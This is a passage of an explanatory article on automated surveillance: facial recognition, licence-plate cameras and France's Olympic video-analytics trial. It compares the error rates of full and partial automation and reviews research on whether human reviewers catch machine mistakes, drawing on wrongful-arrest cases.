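Fatigue may have contributed to these results. TSA assumed that an officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, and that tiredness would reduce this rate, but it collected no data on either point. The checklist was a more basic problem, because its signs had little proven connection with a threat. Software that gave the same points to the same signs would not have tired, but it would have had the same flaw. SPOT is therefore stronger evidence against behavioural checklists than for replacing people with machines.

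### What do people still do well?

Macnish wants people to judge intentions. The research on lie detection does not rule this out, because working out what someone is doing is a different task from detecting deception. An operator who sees a man crouching beside a car can look at his hands, the state of the door and whether a dog is with him, without having to read guilt in his face.

Training may add little to people's ability to predict violence. Stainer and colleagues cite studies in which people watched a single video and predicted whether it would turn violent. Untrained viewers did as well as CCTV operators, though this doesn't show that either group did well.

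Experience seems to matter more in deciding where to look. The two operators in Dundee ignored some of the nightclub cameras in the morning and afternoon, but spent much of the night shift on them. They knew the city and when trouble was likely. The recordings totalled only 90 minutes, however, and did not measure how many incidents the operators caught. Expectations about people can be much less reliable than expectations about places, as Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong found when they studied whom British operators chose to watch.

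People can also ask questions. According to GAO, when a SPOT officer noticed something odd about a passenger in the queue, a casual conversation usually settled the matter without a search. Its 2013 review also found more promising results when observers combined behavioural signs with interview techniques, such as asking unexpected questions. An operator in a control room cannot ask the man beside the car what he is doing, but can send a guard to ask him.

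## How many errors does each arrangement make?

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera in a day and ten of them are wanted for robbery. The software flags 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Under full automation, police stop nine wanted people and about 100 innocent ones. More than nine in ten stops are mistakes, because wanted people are even rarer here than abandoned bags were at the railway station.

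If an operator reviews the alerts, approving 90% of the true ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones, police stop about eight wanted people and ten innocent ones. Compared with acting on every alert, they miss one more wanted person but avoid stopping 90 innocent people.

An operator without software can look properly at only part of the crowd. If that part is a tenth, it will contain one wanted person a day on average. The people Donald and colleagues tested spotted about half of the behaviours they were watching for. At that rate, the operator finds one wanted person every two days. Even if the operator wrongly picks out innocent people as rarely as the software does, police will stop ten of them a day.

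Suppose an unblinkered operator reviews the alerts just as well, notices one in five of the wanted people the software missed, and wrongly picks out one in 10,000 of the innocent people it did not flag. The software misses one wanted person a day, so the operator finds one extra wanted person every five days. The operator also adds about ten wrongful stops a day, because the software leaves nearly 100,000 innocent people unflagged.

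| Arrangement | Wanted people stopped | Wanted people missed | Innocent people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Partial, blinkered | 8.1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Partial, unblinkered | 8.3 | 1.7 | 20 |
| Partial, operator approves everything | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Full automation | 9 | 1 | 100 |

### The formulas

Let *N* be the number of people and *p* the base rate. The software flags a share *s* of the targets and a share *f* of everyone else. The operator approves a share *a* of the true alerts and a share *b* of the false ones.

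| Arrangement | Targets found | Innocent people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | *N* × *p* × *s* | *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* |
| Partial, blinkered | *N* × *p* × *s* × *a* | *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b* |
| Partial, unblinkered | *N* × *p* × [*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*] | *N* × (1 − *p*) × [*f* × *b* + (1 − *f*) × *v*] |
| Manual | *N* × *p* × *c* × *m* | *N* × (1 − *p*) × *c* × *g* |

An unblinkered operator finds a share *u* of the targets the software missed and wrongly picks out a share *v* of the innocent people it did not flag. In the manual system, the operator looks at a share *c* of the crowd, recognises a share *m* of the targets in it and wrongly picks out a share *g* of the innocent people.

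For a blinkered system, dividing the targets found by the innocent people stopped gives the odds that a stop is justified:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/*f* × *a*/*b*

Each check multiplies the odds that a person is a target by how much more often it passes a target than an innocent person. In the example, the starting odds are 1/9,999 and the two checks have ratios of 900 and 9, which gives 1/9,999 × 900 × 9, or about 0.8 justified stops for every wrongful one. If an operator tosses a coin over each alert, the operator's ratio is one. Half of the innocent people flagged go free, but so do half of the targets, so the proportion of mistaken stops stays the same.

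The values of *a* and *b* have to come from the software's own alerts because whatever misleads the software may also mislead the operator, as with the bag owners hidden behind a pillar.

An unblinkered operator finds more targets than full automation only if *u* is greater than *s*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *s*). If the software catches 90% of targets, the operator in the example would have to find more than 90% of those it missed, which is unrealistic. If the software catches half, the operator would need to find just over 10% of the rest. This supports Macnish's view that unblinkered operators make most sense while the software is poor.

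### One false alert in 300,000, or one in 200?

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. If a face's similarity score reaches a threshold, officers nearby receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person. These officers can see the whole street, so in principle they could spot wanted people the system misses. But hardly anyone could memorise a long watchlist, so they will recognise few wanted people without an alert.

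The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in London between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and 962 arrests.

The force correctly reports its false alerts as 0.0003% of faces, or about one in 300,000, which is a passer-by's chance of setting one off. One in 208 alerts was false, which helps an officer judge how far to trust an alert. There was also one false alert for every 96 arrests, which compares the mistakes with the benefit.

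Officers stopped six of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged and spoke to each for under five minutes. Eight of the ten were black. If a stop counts as action against someone, six of the false alerts were final false positives, and the officers' check removed at most four. If only an arrest counts, the check removed all ten.

Some stops are much worse than a five-minute conversation. After a false alert in February 2024, before this count began, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents, according to the local news site South West Londoner.

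#### Twice as many errors, or six times?

Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, nine of them false, and police made 122 arrests. The force gives an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the number of false alerts as a share of faces scanned. As a share of all alerts, false alerts were 3.1%. The first rate is about twice London's, and the second is more than six times London's.

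Civil Liberties Australia disputes the police's calculation method, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The police commissioner stressed that no false alert had led to an arrest, but said each had led to an interaction. On the stricter count, all nine false alerts were final false positives.

As with SPOT, whether a correct alert counts as a success depends on the aim. Half of the Australian alerts (146) identified registered sex offenders, whom officers then approached. In London, more than half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

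#### Two trials with one false alert each

By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and received only one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is an error rate of 100% when measured against alerts, but 0.0003% when measured against faces scanned, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police presents as a success.

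A Metropolitan Police trial in Croydon, south London, also produced one false alert. More than 470,000 people walked past its cameras, according to Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. But there the police made 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, or one every 35 minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. At that rate, the cameras must have run for about 100 hours over the six months. The police made about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned.

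One false alert is too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but nothing here suggests that the railway system flagged innocent people more often. It differed in producing no correct alerts. The published totals don't show whether nobody on its watchlist walked past or the software missed those who did. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the railway trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. British Transport Police still announced an extension of the trial in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

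| System | Scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million faces | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | 1,380,882 faces | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 faces | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how many targets walk past. If the crowd in the opening example contained 100 wanted people instead of ten, 47% of the same software's alerts would be correct instead of 8%. The Metropolitan Police's false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. Better software could explain the fall, but so could longer watchlists or cameras in places where more wanted people pass.

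The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* counts 12 false alerts in 2025 among more than three million faces. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion that passed by 14 votes to 3, cites the same figures as evidence that the technology is "increasingly incredibly accurate". The figures are evidence that it rarely flags the wrong person, but they do not include people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

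A force can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold for a match, but the system will then miss more wanted people. According to POST, some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out how many people a system misses at that setting, police could add volunteers' faces to the watchlist, have the volunteers walk past the cameras and count the alerts.

### Most alerts wrong, no wrongful stops

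In Roseville, California, cameras read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with a "hotlist" of plates linked to stolen vehicles or serious crimes. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and were correct in the other 416. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024 and reports that the cameras also failed to alert police to some wanted vehicles.

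Flock, which supplies the cameras, has at various times claimed an accuracy of between 93% and 99%. This can be consistent with Roseville's figure. If the cameras read a million plates and get 99% of them right, they will misread 10,000. Most of the misread plates will match nothing on the hotlist, but if one in 500 matches a wanted plate, there will be 20 false alerts. If the cameras also correctly read the plates of ten wanted cars, two-thirds of all alerts will be false.

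TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that the cameras in Roseville misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8. Flock blamed the town's decision to photograph cars only from behind to avoid recording drivers' faces.

The department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the hotlist plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers then look for the car, read the physical plate in case the photograph is blurred, and confirm the number with the dispatcher. In the formulas, *b* was zero, but the department gives no figure for *a*, so it is unclear how many wanted cars got away during the checks. TechSpot notes that California does not require police to verify alerts in this way.

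Reading the plate again does not help if the list is wrong. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports on an audit of 210.5 million plate readings in Los Angeles in August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the alert was an accurate match, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Many owners had already recovered their cars, but nobody had removed the plates from the list.

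Those 161 errors amount to one in 1.3 million readings, but police recovered only 337 stolen cars in the same two months, so there was roughly one error for every two recoveries. 404 Media reports that police pulled over all 161 drivers, but the audit passage it quotes supports only the claim that officers accepted the match and later found that the car was not stolen. Still, a stop of this kind can be frightening, because officers often treat it as high-risk, which means calling for backup and air support and ordering the driver out of the car.

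### France's Olympic trial

"Abandoned" and "overcrowded" are harder to define than a number plate match. France tested software designed to detect such situations around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, under a law that allowed the experiment until 31 March 2025. It attracted interest partly because the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators.

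*Rapport d'information*, a report for the French Senate (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), records 47 uses of the software at about 30 events, with about 800 cameras. The Paris police, SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used a product from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used one from Videtics. The software could look for eight kinds of situation and did not use facial recognition. It alerted operators, who decided what to do because the law barred decisions about individuals based on the software alone.

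The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), found the software broadly satisfactory at detecting people in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and overcrowding. The software's results were uneven for abandoned objects and guns, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen over. There were too few crowd-surge alerts to assess how well it detected surges.

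| User and period | Event | Alerts | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, 56 days at six events | Person in forbidden area | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, 56 days at six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
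| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |

Many of the mistakes were ones a person would rarely make. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, station furniture caused 94, and things like puddles, reflections and changes in the light caused 35. The software also mistook people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, for objects. In Cannes, the gun detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed some police officers' guns. The fire detectors reacted to car headlights and illuminated signs.

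Other errors came from the cameras' position. Someone standing on a platform can appear to be on the track, because a flat picture shows their head and chest in front of the rails. The software also could not tell a bag's owner from a stranger, so it had trouble when the owner walked away and a stranger then stood beside the bag.

#### A correct alert about a bucket

The evaluation distinguishes alerts that are technically wrong from those that are technically correct but useless, such as an alert about a cleaner's bucket left on a platform. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 102 were technically correct. But 81 of those concerned cleaning and maintenance equipment, and SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant. The error rate was therefore 62% by the first standard and 92% by the second.

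The gap was even wider at RATP. Three-quarters of its system's 2,085 alerts during the Olympics were technically correct, but RATP classed only 14 as operationally relevant. So many police and security staff were already there that the software had little to add. One event could also produce many alerts, because the system could repeat an alert every 30 seconds. A track worker who stayed in view for ten minutes could account for 20 "correct" detections of an intruder.

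At the Cannes film festival, the software produced 37,194 alerts. Operators processed 25,639 of them, none of which required an on-site check, and left the other 11,555 unprocessed. The city later raised the alert threshold and chose better-placed cameras, and staff found the system much easier to work with. In all its trials, the city sent officers to check only one alert, about a weapon at the Christmas market, which was an unsharpened katana won at a fairground stall.

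Few alerts elsewhere led to action on the ground. The Paris police made one intervention that they would not have made without the software, and SNCF made seven, including three in trials before the Games. RATP referred 62 cases to its security control room, which sent staff to some of them. As the evaluation points out, an operator who checks an alert and finds nothing wrong has still done something useful. But the same could be said of an operator who checks a camera at random, and the trial did not compare the two.

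#### How much did the software miss?

To count the events that software misses, somebody has to watch the same footage and record everything that happens. The evaluation committee asked users several times to do this for a sample, but only some did, and only occasionally. They said they lacked the time and staff.

SNCF later reviewed its incident reports and found no case that the software should have detected on the cameras and at the times in question. When overcrowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to detect it had a view of the crowd. That would not count as a software error, but passengers were no better protected than if the software had missed the overcrowding.

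The Paris police ran no systematic check. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, the software detected two police patrols entering a restricted area. Committee members asked whether it had missed any others, and records showed that only those two had entered. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one camera on one day. The committee would have liked staff to test the software by staging events, such as leaving a bag on a platform.

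Some of the low false-alarm rates also reflect high alert thresholds. Users often set the overcrowding detector to react only to more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and at the Cannes festival it detected nothing. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd surges so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Without a count of missed events, we cannot tell whether there were no alerts because nothing happened or because the thresholds were too high.

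Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended extending the experiment, with clearer rules for evaluating it. All four users wanted to keep the software or at least go on testing it.

### What if nobody checked?

These trials also suggest what full automation would do with the same software, because without an operator every alert leads to action. Roseville's police would have stopped 1,011 cars because of a misread plate and 416 because of a correct one. SNCF would have sent staff to 270 objects to find 21 worth checking. In London, the difference would have been small, with ten wrongful stops instead of six. An operator helps most when the software's alerts are least reliable, as long as there are not too many alerts to check.

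Traffic enforcement suits full automation better, partly because offences are common. Suppose a system like the Dutch one that fines the owners of uninsured cars covers a million cars. If 2% of them are uninsured, and the insurance records wrongly show 0.1% of the insured ones as uninsured, the system will send out 20,000 correct fines and 980 wrong ones, so fewer than 5% of the fines are mistakes. The software in the opening example also wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people, but more than 90% of the stops it prompted were mistakes.

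A fine is also easier to reverse than an arrest, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. In Roseville, the police knew about the 1,011 misreads because staff had checked each alert. When software issues the penalty, the authority usually learns of an error only if the driver contests the fine, so successful appeals show only the minimum number of errors. They don't include drivers who pay a small fine to avoid the paperwork. The authority could get a better estimate by having staff check a random sample of fines against the original evidence.

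## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The Roseville police department reported that, by its own count, staff caught all 1,011 number plates that the cameras had misread. In London, officers stopped six of the ten people facial recognition had wrongly flagged. Partial automation needs reviewers who catch errors as reliably as Roseville's staff did. People often miss them, and psychologists have spent more than thirty years studying why.

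### Why people stop checking

Complacency is a failure of monitoring. When a machine has worked well for a while and the operator has other things to do, the operator checks it less and less. Automation bias affects the decision itself, when someone accepts the machine's output without enough checking or despite better evidence.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues distinguish two mistakes an operator can make when the system is wrong. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong output, for example by sending a guard to a bag flagged as abandoned although its owner is visible beside it. In an omission error, the operator does nothing because no alert appeared, although a monitor shows a theft in progress. Only an unblinkered operator, who has other monitors to look at, can make an omission error.

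They also suggest two motives for relying too much on a machine. One is to save mental effort. The other is "moral buffering", which means sharing the decision with the machine so that a bad outcome is easier to live with.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides early evidence of complacency. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, the first group was catching far fewer of the missed faults than the second. But when watching for engine faults was the only task, people caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to come more from divided attention than from idleness, and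 an operator with a radio, a telephone and a wall of monitors has to divide their attention too.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but when the automation failed, people coped worse and knew less about what was going on. This harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. On that evidence, software that marks a suspicious bag is safer than software that recommends sending a guard, because the first leaves the operator to decide what to do.

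### Advice from a robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 558 people on a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked the place as containing enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

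The robot described itself as fallible, but the participants did not know that its advice was random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, they reversed their choice in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). Across all disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. They almost never changed their minds when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over the whole task fell about half as much, by roughly nine and twelve percentage points.

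The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid was no more persuasive than one on a screen. Even a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box led people to reverse 65% of the choices it contradicted.

Some of this deference was reasonable, since someone who is unsure should listen to a better adviser. The participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in both experiments those who changed their minds had been less sure than those who didn't. When asked to compare, participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. But the participants never learned whether the robot had been right, so they had no good grounds for thinking it a better adviser.

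### Cadets who ignored the labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues obtained a very different result in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near some soldiers and took out a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone, and they had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like the ones image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

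The 54 cadets who saw clear footage made the right decision 78% of the time, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for the other 27. Accuracy fell to 69%, and the labels again had no significant effect. These cadets were right 72% of the time with wrong labels, 69% with correct labels and 67% with none.

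But with only 27 people making 12 decisions each, the study had about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so it could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. More of the cadets who saw blurred footage also said the labels had influenced them.

### What might explain the difference?

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues looked separately at cases where the robot contradicted a decision the participant had already made. The Australian team compared average accuracy with and without labels, which makes any effect look smaller.

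The evidence in front of the participants was probably more important. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot gave its assessment, so people could compare the assessment only with a fading memory and never saw the random robot make a mistake. The cadets could keep looking at the object in the stranger's hand and see when a label was wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

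This explanation is still a hypothesis. Blurring the footage should have made the cadets rely more on the labels, but their decisions showed no sign of this. However, the cadets still had plenty of time to look at the blurred clips.

Training may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 people in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting.

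If protecting people depends on visible evidence, an operator reviewing a bag alert is fairly well placed to catch a mistake, because the bag's owner may be in the picture, but checking a face is harder.

### When the machine is better at the task

The average person is wrong 10–30% of the time when judging whether two pictures show the same stranger, though a few people are almost always right, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* notes that the best algorithms rival trained forensic examiners.

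*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which participants compared pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious algorithm. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. As the title indicates, people rely on the algorithm more when they have less time.

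In later experiments, people matched faces more accurately with software's help than without it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the software also helps when mismatched pairs are rare, which is when people tend to miss them. But in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, most people who had the algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

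Reviewers may find it especially hard to catch the mistakes that lead to wrongful stops. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* points out that an algorithm set to avoid false positives will make few of them, and those few will probably involve people who look alike. A reviewer can easily see that a mask caused the software to miss a match, but may be unable to tell two lookalikes apart. A reviewer's average score on face-matching tests may therefore be a poor guide to how many of the software's false alerts they would reject.

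An officer on the street has an advantage over one comparing photographs at a desk, because the officer on the street can ask for a name and documents. This only helps if the officer gives them more weight than the alert. Shaun Thompson showed officers several documents, and they still held him for half an hour.

### Is the pair better than its better half?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by just under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

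*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments and add them to a continually updated analysis. By October 2026, its estimate of the difference was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The two intervals overlap, so the difference has not clearly grown, but it remains when newer studies are included.

These averages count against the idea that adding a person always helps. They test Macnish's division of work less directly, because in it the software and the person do different jobs. Still, the pattern suggests that a person is useful when they can judge something more reliably than the software. SNCF's operators could do this when recognising a cleaner's bucket, but a reviewer comparing two similar faces may have no such advantage.

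Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose software raises 100 alerts, of which 90 are right. A reviewer rejects five of the ten false alerts, but also ten of the true ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, so a meta-analysis would count the software and reviewer together as worse than the software alone, even though half as many innocent people are stopped. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the ten missed targets would have done.

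### Arrests after a face match

Several American police forces have arrested the wrong person after using facial recognition. In most of these cases, investigators used the software to search a database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect, not to scan a crowd. Such a search can return an innocent lookalike even when the culprit is not in the database.

In *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, Yu and Wessler list 14 people who were wrongfully arrested. The latest is Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her. In their account, a bank in Maryland was looking for a woman who had impersonated customers and withdrawn their money. The bank's investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied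 with Williams's name.

The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties were told only that the woman had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Reviewers can hardly allow for a machine's errors if they don't know a machine was involved. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail.

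One of the three forces, in Anne Arundel County, told The Banner that it corroborates outside tips before applying for criminal charges.

In at least seven of the 14 cases, police put the person's photograph in a line-up and a witness picked it out. The line-up is not an independent check, because the software has already chosen someone who resembles the culprit. The other photographs show people who resemble the culprit less, so an honest witness is likely to choose the software's candidate. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), a Florida man named Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime. According to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, police replied that they had not relied on the software alone, because two witnesses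 had also identified him. He was later cleared.

Other errors should have been easier to catch. Michael Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that pointed to someone else.

Some officers seem to have treated the software's suggestion as a finding. A Washington Post investigation, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, found one police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The investigation also found cases where police had no independent evidence, and in most of these they had broken their own department's rules.

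The police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a rule that a match was only a lead, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit continue in November 2026. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

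We can't work out an error rate from these cases because nobody knows how many searches police have run, and a detective who correctly discards a false match doesn't make the news. The ACLU's list also omits Osorio and a Miami man whose arrest The Washington Post reported. The cases do show that police can add a second and third check without adding any independent evidence.

### A plate with two digits missing

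In June 2026, police in Los Angeles recorded that a number plate had gone missing after a photo shoot. The plate read 34 03 DTM, with the middle digits in small type, as New Jersey prints them on manufacturers' plates. The record in the national crime database, NCIC, contained only 34 DTM.

Four days later, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota. The driver, Joel Feder, was a motoring journalist reviewing the car, and its plate read 34 10 DTM. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, Feder describes officers with their hands on their guns shouting at him to get out. They had been looking for the car for two days.

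An officer had checked the alert by looking up the plate, 34 DTM, in NCIC and had found it listed, according to Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026). But the alert also came from NCIC, so the check could only repeat the mistake. In its defence, the department told FOX 9 that an officer who typed in the plate by hand would have received the same information (*Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*).

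The photograph attached to the alert was a better check. When an officer showed it to Feder, he could clearly read the 10. Dispatchers in Roseville compare the photograph in each alert with the listed plate before anyone stops a car. Doing so here would probably have revealed the missing digits.

Flock, which also supplied the cameras in Plymouth, expects officers to check the software's matches. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the software deliberately flags any plate containing the listed characters, because police sometimes have only part of a number. Flock says it trains officers to compare the scanned plate with the listed characters. The software's designers left it to officers to catch partial matches, but the officer in Plymouth relied on the database.

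Plymouth's police could clear Feder in their own records, but only the agency that had entered the plate could change NCIC, so the mistake remained there after it was found. The police report names that agency as the Los Angeles Police Department, while Feder later identified it as the county sheriff's department in *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*. The same record then led police in Nebraska to stop another motoring journalist, Esterdahl, whose Range Rover had a similar plate. He spent an hour and a half at the roadside, as he describes in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). The officer could not clear him quickly because press cars are often missing from the vehicle database too.

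Such stops can be dangerous. Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) analysed 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate cameras contributed to action against an innocent person. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at people before realising their mistake. Machines misread the plate in about a third of the cases, and in the rest people entered the wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed. The institute is suing two cities over such cameras, and it took its cases from news reports and court records, which probably favour the most dramatic stops.

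The institute found only one place, Oak Park in Illinois, that regularly published figures. In a typical reporting period there, at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert ended with officers releasing the driver because of a data problem.

### What makes a check work?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that catching a machine's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can detect them, and whether the reviewer can do anything useful about them. Many proposed remedies address only the reviewer's attention.

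#### Deciding first

One proposal is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still changed their answer to match the machine's in most cases where the two disagreed. But deciding first leaves a record of the disagreement, so a control room could require a closer look whenever an operator switches to the machine's answer. This procedure is harder to arrange for alerts, because an operator who receives one already knows what the software found.

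#### Adding a second reviewer

*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone. The pairs were just as likely to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems that the system had not flagged. Training people about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

The face-match arrests suggest why having another person check a match may add so little. The detective, the witness and the software all relied on the same resemblance. A phone record or a work rota would have been a better check than a second opinion on the photograph.

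Detroit has adopted a rule along these lines. After a settlement with Robert Williams, another man on the ACLU's list, its police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law. The list includes no Detroit arrest after February 2023, but it includes only three from the city in total, so this is weak evidence that the rule works.

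#### Tolerating false alerts

Macnish suggested that frequent false alerts would keep operators awake. The 1993 simulator study gives this some support, because people monitored a system better when its reliability varied. Roseville and London also seem to support him. In Roseville, most alerts were false and staff caught every misread, whereas in London false alerts were rare and officers acted on most of them. But a misread plate is obvious to anyone who compares it with the photograph, while a lookalike is harder to spot, so the comparison doesn't show that the frequency of false alerts made the difference.

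The number of alerts matters as well as the share that are false. Roseville received about two a day, few enough to check each one properly. At the Cannes film festival, operators had so many that they left almost a third unprocessed. False alerts can also make operators trust the software less, as happened with the cadets, many of whom went on to doubt correct labels. In real use, each false alert also means that an operator examines an innocent person for no good reason.

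#### Planting test alerts

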